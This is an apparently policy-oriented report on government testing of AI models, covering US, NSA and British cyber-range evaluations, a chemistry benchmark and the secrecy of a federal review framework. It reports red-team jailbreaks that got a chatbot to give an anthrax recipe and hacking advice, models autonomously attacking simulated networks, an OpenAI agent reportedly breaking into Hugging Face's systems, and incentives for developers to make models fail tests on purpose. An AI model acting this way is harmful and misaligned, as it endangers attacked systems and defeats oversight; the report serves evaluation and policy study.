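They also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it six and seven times.

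With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and six successes with a rate from 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap, so the number of completed attacks is only weak evidence of a difference between Kimi K3 and its American rivals. The average number of steps is better evidence because every attempt contributes to it. Small differences on ExploitBench also call for caution. In its report of 8 July the centre had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, not 24%, a difference of about a third of Kimi K3's lead.

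The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a foothold inside. They said the range is easier to attack than a real network because nobody defends it, the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path to the goal. TechInformed concluded more narrowly that the model can finish this path under test conditions, and that the result doesn't show how reliably it could attack real companies. That reading is safer for predicting damage, but the test is still useful as a warning because an attacker with the weights can try a thousand weak targets and would need to succeed against only a few per cent of them.

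As in the GLM-5.2 tests, the American models ran without their system-level safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, but they stopped none of the attacks it attempted. The comparison therefore overstates how much hacking help a customer of the American companies can get, but it is realistic for someone who downloads Kimi K3.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can get that right and still make a serious mistake on the way. Counting an attack's steps towards its goal, as the range does, is an improvement on a single pass or fail, but a government agency that wants to use an agent also needs to know what else the agent did. The centre's separate test for hijacked agents covers part of that question.

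### DualChem and the measurement of uplift

In October 2026 the centre's work on chemistry produced a benchmark named DualChem. Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI developers, made it under a February 2025 research agreement with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose chemistry as the first subject.

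DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad ends, on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Earlier benchmarks in this field mostly contained openly harmful requests. Experts chose the questions for DualChem, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of a question on how to synthesise a protein, where the same process could lead to a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale keeps the questions from developers.

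Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on each score is about 4 points, much smaller than the gap between typical and top models. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

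A modest gain in a model's accuracy can greatly raise a novice's chance of completing a long procedure, even if the novice could still easily fail. Suppose a synthesis has five steps, the novice cannot spot a wrong answer, and the errors are independent. A model that is right 50% of the time would get all five steps right about 3% of the time, and one that is right 67% of the time would do so about 13.5% of the time, more than four times as often. These figures are only an illustration, because real novices can also search the web, ask again or notice that a reaction has failed.

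Sehwag said the aim was to find out how much uplift a novice could get from a model. DualChem measures whether a model answers the questions and whether its answers are correct, but it does not measure uplift directly because no novices take part. Scale also has a commercial interest in the approach. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could easily repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about, but that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

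A month later, on 24 November, the centre published a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. "SI" is the president's new term for AI. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

Guidance is useful here because uplift trials easily go wrong, above all by being too small. Suppose 20% of people with ordinary tools can complete a task. If 60% can do it with an AI model, a trial with about 20 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model raises the rate only to 30%, a trial needs about 290 people in each group for the same chance. A small trial that finds no uplift therefore makes a large effect unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one, which could still matter a great deal if many people use the model.

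### Two directors, one halt and a small budget

The centre lost two directors in the first seven months of 2026. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Other accounts attribute the decision to the White House. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign, and that some officials linked this to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

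Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, took over and approved the May agreements. Officials had the announcement removed from NIST's website soon after it was made. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that a new director would follow in the coming weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent director in early November.

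Between these departures, officials including Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal. The order, which President Trump signed in June, gave security agencies a larger role in assessing frontier models. The centre kept testing models internally and working with other agencies.

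The halt was narrower than some later descriptions suggest. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out on 8 July and 23 July, both after the instruction. Both models are Chinese, so officials may have made an exception for them, or may have relaxed the order for a time. In August members of Congress asked why the reports on models had stopped. Guidance continued, however. The centre issued joint guidance with the National Security Agency's AI security centre under their new names, Scale published DualChem in October, and the draft on uplift appeared in late November. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) therefore overstated the halt by November in describing the centre as no longer publishing its research at all.

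A company that tests its own models can still get the centre's advice on method. But a hospital or city government choosing between two models has lost a source of independent results, and outside scientists can no longer check the centre's work against its own guidance.

Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. Transformer put its funds for 2026 at about $15 million, because it also had half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. Britain's institute has roughly six to eight times as much, depending on which figure one uses. Computing is probably not the main expense. Ten full attempts at the test "The Last Ones" use at most a billion tokens, which would cost about $3,500 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's output price. Even at ten times that price, the bill would be small next to the salaries of people who can write and check such tests. The budget therefore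 mostly limits how many specialists the centre can hire, and it competes for them with the companies it tests.

### Closer to the White House

In October Channel NewsAsia relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If that is right, the June instruction to stop publishing came partly from someone who had a share in running the centre, not simply from a rival agency. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

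Critics fear that the administration could alter or play down findings that embarrass it or the AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that such institutions need nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected to treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. Toh thinks this approach neglects risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, which security agencies have little reason to test for.

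The counterargument is that independence has not brought the centre much influence. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the centre seems to have tested the model concerned only days before it went offline. Fall had reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. Yet Transformer concluded that the evaluations did little to shape the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. A White House official gave The Information a similar reason for the move, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Supporters also expect staff working near the president to get more prominence and perhaps more money.

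Britain offers some support for this view. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of its AI Security Institute, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes tests of leading models. The White House, however, has restricted the American centre's publications while drawing its staff closer, and its reported role in removing Burns suggests that it cares about a director's past employers. More influence over decisions would be a gain for the centre, but with publication restricted, the public could not tell whether those decisions followed the evidence.

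The centre would still be exposed to politics if it stayed at the Commerce Department, as Lutnick's comments on DeepSeek showed. The department exists to promote American business, which can conflict with reporting that an American product is dangerous. Congress has considered bills that would write the centre's duties into law, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department. A legal duty to publish its results would probably protect its independence better than a move, provided the law made an exception for classified results.

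AI companies want the centre to survive. OpenAI called for it to have more resources and responsibilities, and discussed its importance with administration officials. The companies' support may reflect respect for its staff, but they also have reason to prefer a civilian centre whose tests are voluntary to security officials who could delay a release. David Sacks, an investor and then a White House adviser on AI, worried about such delays whoever ran the tests.

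Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, questioned what government testing is for when the largest developers are building their own evaluation teams or hiring outside firms. Developers can limit those firms' access or stop using them. A government centre does not rely on income from the companies it tests, and it can use classified knowledge that a private firm lacks. Under voluntary agreements, though, the companies still control what the centre may examine.

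The new reporting line may change. As of November, the Defense Department's chief information officer was due to replace Cairncross as National Cyber Director, according to The New Republic's *Trump Team Axes Cybersecurity Official at the Worst Time*.

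## The National Security Agency's classified benchmark

In June 2026 President Trump made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which commercial models are unusually good at hacking. The NSA's tests are secret, and so is the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", whereas CAISSI has published many of its hacking scores and much of its method.

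The NSA both breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, and its AI security centre is part of the protective work. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced the centre in September 2023. He placed it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which helps defence companies resist hackers, above all from China and Russia, according to AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023).

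Much of the public work of the centre, now called SISC, is advice. In October 2026 the NSA announced ten practices that SISC had written with CAISSI and other agencies for organisations that test AI agents (NSA, 2026). The practices cover agents that do something their users did not intend, such as getting round network restrictions, moving sensitive data or breaking into a system during a test. Trump's order of June 2026 makes the NSA's director responsible for the classified benchmark and does not mention the centre, so it is unclear whether SISC's staff run the tests.

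### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Mythos Preview, because it could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could repair them. Anthropic gave it only to organisations that would use it for defence. About 40 had access at first, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, and about 150 by June, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The NSA was an early user, although its parent department, the Pentagon, was then trying to block Anthropic as a supplier.

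At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) also reports that an unnamed official told the Associated Press the model had identified weaknesses in secure systems during a test. This is a more cautious claim, since finding a flaw is easier than using it to get in. The official's account is probably safer to rely on, because Warner was repeating what someone else had told him.

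An order that the White House had ready in May would have given the government access to new models for 90 days before release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the testing in that draft as mandatory. Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version that set the period at 30 days and was explicitly voluntary. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the change "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. This is plausible if the government tests a model while the company finishes its own checks. Thirty days is several times longer than the week or less that Britain's AI Security Institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

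### Section 3, clause by clause

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending government and private networks against hackers, but Section 3 deals with AI models. It set a 60-day deadline for the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. The three agencies had to consult White House officials and NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

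Clause (a) requires a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would stay below it, however dangerous it was. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own score.

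Under the same clause, the NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether "determination" means setting the threshold or judging each model. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director does both. NIST helps design the process, but the director doesn't have to consult it on the determination. CAISI, the NIST centre that had tested dozens of models by then, therefore has no guaranteed say in which models are covered.

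Clause (b) sets up the voluntary framework, in which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. The 30 days run up to the model's release to "other trusted partners". News reports often say, incorrectly, that they run up to the public release. For example, if a company planned to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, two months before the public.

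The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The purpose is to let defenders of critical infrastructure use a powerful model before attackers can. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get such help, but it sets no criteria for choosing among them.

Clause (c) rules out reading anything in the section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

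### A voluntary review and a compulsory label

The NSA's review is voluntary under the order, though some accounts describe it as compulsory. A company can refuse to hand over a model and release it the next day without breaking any rule in section 3. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that Trump could not lawfully have made the review compulsory, because the order relies on no existing statute that would allow this and Congress has not passed a new one.

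Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company can decline the programme but not the designation, which the NSA assigns using a benchmark that the company can neither see nor contest. His objection holds for released models, which the NSA can test like any other customer. It is weaker for unreleased models, because the NSA cannot run a benchmark on a model it cannot access, so a company that withholds its model until release also avoids an early designation.

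The label carries no legal duty, but it could still harm a company, for instance if customers or foreign governments learned of it and became alarmed. Biometric Update pointed out that there is no published appeal process, and the order's closing provisions bar anyone from using the order to enforce a right in court.

The lack of an appeal matters most for models near the threshold, where luck can decide the result. Suppose, for illustration, that the NSA covers any model that completes a simulated break-in in at least half of its attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would have about a 37% chance of reaching that threshold in ten attempts, but only about a 3% chance in 100. A company that knew the number of attempts could ask for more, but under the order it may learn neither the number nor the score.

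Critics have a better case when they cite events outside the order. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these events as proof that the framework is voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

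The export controls came from a separate legal power that the government could have used without the June order. It is therefore more accurate to call the review voluntary, under an administration that has shown it can hurt a company by other means. The distinction matters for remedies because publishing the framework would not limit the export controls, and a court that struck down the controls would leave section 3 unchanged. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had warned its clients that the review windows and the partner scheme could become something companies feel obliged to follow.

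### The framework the companies could not copy

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework had met the order's deadline, but did not release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Observers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies only the benchmark. An official replied that the White House does not broadcast everything that is unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials showed the final text to selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy.

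Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework does not define "state-of-the-art abilities" or "national security risks". One person summed up the government's approach as telling companies they would know when they were making a frontier model, "you know what I mean". The framework's definition of a covered model is wider than the order's in one respect, because national security risks could include more than hacking.

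The framework reportedly requires high-security storage for the models during the review, limits on which employees can use them, and detailed logs of who does. It does not seem to specify whether the government or the company owns the storage. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, but nobody has described the red team. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Results from a late version are more likely to apply to the released product, but the company has less time to fix any problems the testers find.

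| Item | Does the order classify it? | What the public knew by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks | Yes | They measure hacking ability |
| The threshold | Yes, as part of the benchmarking process | Nothing |
| The list of covered models | Not expressly | No list |
| The voluntary framework | No | Leaked fragments |
| The trusted partners | No | Neither names nor criteria |
| Which companies submit models | No | OpenAI has confirmed that it submitted one |

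The order makes no exception for open-weight models. The framework does, and it also states that nothing in it restricts such models after their release. A company can withdraw a closed model or change its safeguards, as Anthropic's experience in June showed, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A test before release would therefore be more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one. One argument for the exception is that many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA, and American agencies can download the weights themselves. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 before its weights were due, without any framework, but only because Moonshot offered the model as a service first.

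According to Axios, the framework also has no procedure for companies to publicly report harm that a model does before its release. This was already a concern by September because an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit over the undisclosed rules in early September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a call for publication by a coalition of groups from the left and the right. Stan's concern about competition is serious because a large company that has read the framework can plan its releases around it, while a smaller rival has to guess whether its next model will be covered. CBS News reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also wrote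 to the White House to object. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported that the framework was still unreleased in mid-October.

Secrecy about partners invites suspicion even if officials choose them fairly. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that grants early access to the Republican National Committee but refuses it to the Democratic National Committee. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. For instance, a rule that partners must run a power grid, a hospital or a payment system would exclude both party committees without revealing anything about the benchmark.

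### The June memorandum and "all the models"

Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum replacing President Biden's from 2024. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with companies, give staff the most advanced models without delay, and avoid depending on a single supplier, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that agencies must also protect frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries.

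Under another provision, agency heads are to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). A company that sells to the Pentagon might reasonably wonder whether refusing a voluntary review would count against it. There is no public evidence that officials have used the provision this way.

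The NSA therefore has two reasons to want a new model: to test it and to use it. Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, did not distinguish between them at a conference in Maryland on 27 August. "We want access to all the models," he said, adding that the NSA was talking to many companies. He did not name them or say whether any had provided an unreleased system. Access could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it against classified networks. These arrangements differ greatly in what the NSA could learn and what the company would risk. Kosiba also said that staff would always check that the agency's use of the models complied with the law.

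### Who takes part, and the Super Intelligence Force

The clearest evidence that companies use the process is a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process had been "productive". Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the highest level on the company's own scale of hacking risk.

In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) suggested that the NSA's role had grown well beyond the published order. VandeHei wrote that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models, the officials who made the decisions or the legal power they relied on, and the models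 may include Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, whose troubles were already public. If other models were involved, the government has been exercising a veto that clause (c) does not grant, and the companies have chosen not to contest it.

Responsibility for AI policy had meanwhile moved closer to the intelligence agencies. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose office oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.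 Its charter also requires it to review how companies and agencies report hacks and other incidents, which the August framework had left out.

So far the visible results concern tests that companies arrange themselves. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that shortly before the task force began, leading companies signed an accord with the White House, agreeing to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. On 3 December the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

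These audits would not replace the NSA's benchmark. Auditors under the accord check whether a model does things its designers did not intend, while the benchmark measures how well a model can hack when told to. A model that always follows instructions could still be very useful to an attacker, and one that is poor at hacking could still access systems it should leave alone.

### The case for a secret test

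Defenders of the classified benchmark can argue that the test has to be secret because developers train for tests they have seen, and because published tasks and results would show attackers where American defences are weak. They can also argue that the NSA has to run it, because only the NSA knows enough about foreign hackers to write a realistic test, and that knowledge is itself secret.

Z.ai's much weaker performance on CAISSI's private coding benchmark suggests that the worry about training is well founded. With the NSA's benchmark, developers may even have the opposite incentive. A company that wants to avoid the label would prefer a low score, and could train its model to fail the tasks if it knew them. Keeping the tasks secret protects against both kinds of cheating, but the threshold does not need to be secret. If the NSA announced that the label covers any model able to break into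 a small company network without help in half of its attempts, developers still could not prepare for the particular networks in the test.

Keeping the threshold secret stops companies from aiming just short of it, but only until they start receiving answers. A company told only whether each model was covered could submit versions of differing ability, and each answer could halve the range in which the threshold might lie. Five answers would narrow a 100-point scale to about 3 points. The NSA could limit repeat submissions, as NIST did with the TrojAI teams, but companies that take part will always know more about the threshold than others.

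The risk of exposing weaknesses depends on what the tasks contain. Hickok (2026) opposes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. This is a strong reason for secrecy if the tasks use unrepaired flaws or copies of real military networks, but a weak one if the software's makers have already repaired the flaws. CAISSI's ExploitBench consists of repaired flaws, and CAISSI published its scores without helping anyone break into Chrome. Criminals can use a published score to see which model is worth stealing, but the companies reveal this themselves, as OpenAI did with its rating of Astra.

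Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* takes a similar position. It accepts secrecy for details that could help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Tech Policy Press ran a more practical version of the idea. Officials could publish a simple screen, based on computing power or particular abilities, so that developers know when to expect a review, and keep the red-team tests behind it classified. American export rules for computer chips already use public measures such as processor speed. Computing power is a crude guide to hacking ability, since newer models often do more with less of it, but a crude screen is good enough if it only triggers a proper test.

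VandeHei supports the last part of the argument, writing that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models. This is too strong as a general statement, since CAISI has tested such models before release, and Britain's AI Security Institute publishes the results of running them on simulated networks. The NSA's specific advantage is that it knows how foreign intelligence services break in and what the most secret American networks look like. That is a reason for the NSA to write some of the tasks, but it does not follow that its director should also set the pass mark and judge each model.

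The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, MITRE's security centre and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the benchmark and check the findings, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with clearances, and the Software Engineering Institute helped to test TrojAI's detectors. They do not depend on money from AI companies, but several depend on money from the Pentagon, the NSA's parent, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting pressure from above. The extra step would also use up part of the 30 days.

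Hickok also complains about oversight. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The intelligence committees of both houses can question the NSA in closed session, but their members cannot share what they learn with colleagues who write laws on AI, and the committees may not regard testing a commercial product as an intelligence matter. This may change after the November elections, in which the Democrats won both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House.

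Much of the disagreement is about the benchmark's purpose. Semafor's *View* concedes that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars. It replies that AI testing is too immature to certify anything as safe, and that the framework is valuable mainly because it gives the government early knowledge of new hacking abilities, which the government would want to keep private anyway. If that is the aim, secrecy does little harm. Homeland Security News Wire assumes instead that governments evaluate models to give the public a trustworthy second opinion, which a secret evaluation cannot do. The text of the order is closer to Semafor's view, since it does not promise to certify models as safe. Semafor's defence becomes weaker, however, once officials use what they learn to hold back a release, because the decision then affects customers and competitors who cannot examine it.

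### An agency that uses the models it judges

The NSA has a stake in the models it examines. According to officials who spoke to The New York Times, it has been trying out Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it can find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that benefits from a model's hacking ability might set the threshold low to see more models early. It might also prefer not to tell a company about a flaw that its model had found. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 when the export controls hit Anthropic in June, so the agency's interests also differ from those of the rest of the government.

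The second worry has a precedent. For years the NSA kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows and EternalBlue, a tool that exploited it. Hackers published the tool in 2017, and within weeks others had used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals and many other victims. The June order gives the NSA a role in a new clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair. This could make a repeat less likely, because the Treasury and CISA share the responsibility and CISA's job is defence.

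The agency's conduct in late 2026 is somewhat reassuring. Since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISSI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption, according to VandeHei. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Although a codebreaking agency had an obvious motive to keep such findings for itself, the NSA issued a public warning at the beginning of December, sooner than the companies had expected, with instructions for moving to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but no immediate threat.

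The companies already knew about those weaknesses, which limited how long the NSA could have kept quiet. But nobody outside the agency would know about a flaw that it found by running a company's model on its own classified computers, just as the public would not have learned about EternalBlue if nobody had stolen it.

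## Britain's AI Security Institute and its simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release, but unlike the NSA it publishes many of its results. For its hardest hacking test, it disclosed the number of attempts, their cost and an error in the set-up, so outsiders can judge how much the test proves.

### A government tester without legal powers

AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. It cannot demand a model from a company or stop a release. The major laboratories give it advanced models under voluntary agreements, according to Country News. In its review of 2025, AISI said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere had also promised to work with it as part of broader agreements with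 the British government. Microsoft began a similar collaboration in May 2026.

The government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, and AISI's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

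When AISI tests a model's safeguards, its red team attacks the model. The Indian Express describes four experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused direct requests, but it produced a full recipe after an automated program sent it thousands of questions. The same team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In tests of hacking ability, the model attacks a target that AISI supplies. AISI prices these runs by the token, which suggests that the models run on their makers' servers while the target runs on AISI's platform.

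AISI shares the weaknesses it finds with the companies, which try to repair them and report back, but the public learns less. The newspaper withheld the name of the chatbot that gave the anthrax recipe, for safety reasons. AISI's first trends report, in December 2025, covered more than 30 models but aggregated the results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). AISI also works with Britain's security agencies, and there is no public list of what it tells them.

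Companies give AISI access to their models voluntarily, so it has a reason not to embarrass them. The hacking scores it publishes for these models are weak evidence of its independence, since a high score also advertises the model. Its statement that it found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Claude and Gemini, is better evidence because no company gains from it.

A smaller body, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), studies how AI changes the threats to national security and how Britain can defend itself. Pat McFadden, a government minister, announced it in November 2024 as part of the response to Russia and other hostile states that use AI in cyberattacks. The government committed £8.22 million, about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, and invited companies to contribute more. Its founding partners included the intelligence agency GCHQ, GCHQ's National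 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. AISI lists LASR among the partners that give it expertise on AI and hacking.

### How a cyber range measures a model

AISI's early hacking tests were puzzles in which the player exploits a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, AISI began to build its own cyber ranges because the puzzles were unrealistic, were too simple for advanced AI, and seldom included the monitoring that real defenders use. A range contains several operating systems, a realistic network of machines, and defensive software.

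The model controls an agent that can type commands on one machine. AISI gives the agent a goal that takes a chain of steps to reach, such as control of a company's most sensitive systems. The Last Ones, the small company network on which AISI and CAISSI later tested Kimi K3, has a 32-step route planted by its designers. An attempt counts as a full success only if the agent reaches the end.

Over a long chain of steps, small differences in reliability lead to large differences in results. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at each step 95% of the time would finish about 19% of its attempts (0.95³²), and one that succeeded 99% of the time would finish about 72%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so this is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why models went from never finishing a range to finishing it often within a few months.

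The result also depends on how much computing each attempt is allowed. AISI found that raising the usual caps changes how capable a model seems, how hard a task it can solve, and how fast the best models appear to improve. In the December test, the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at that point, about half of the successes would have counted as failures.

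### From the first success to the hardest range

In early 2026 AISI tested seven models on two ranges, and none completed the range called The Last Ones. In April Mythos Preview, which also prompted President Trump's June order on frontier models, became the first to complete it, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed three of ten attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

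Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, because nobody defended these ranges. It also reported that AISI planned to build harder ranges.

The hardest of the new ranges, Zero Energy, took AISI five months to build. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and NCSC helped review its defences. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic, and security software on its machines. The agents' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research section,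 and the designers planted no route to that goal.

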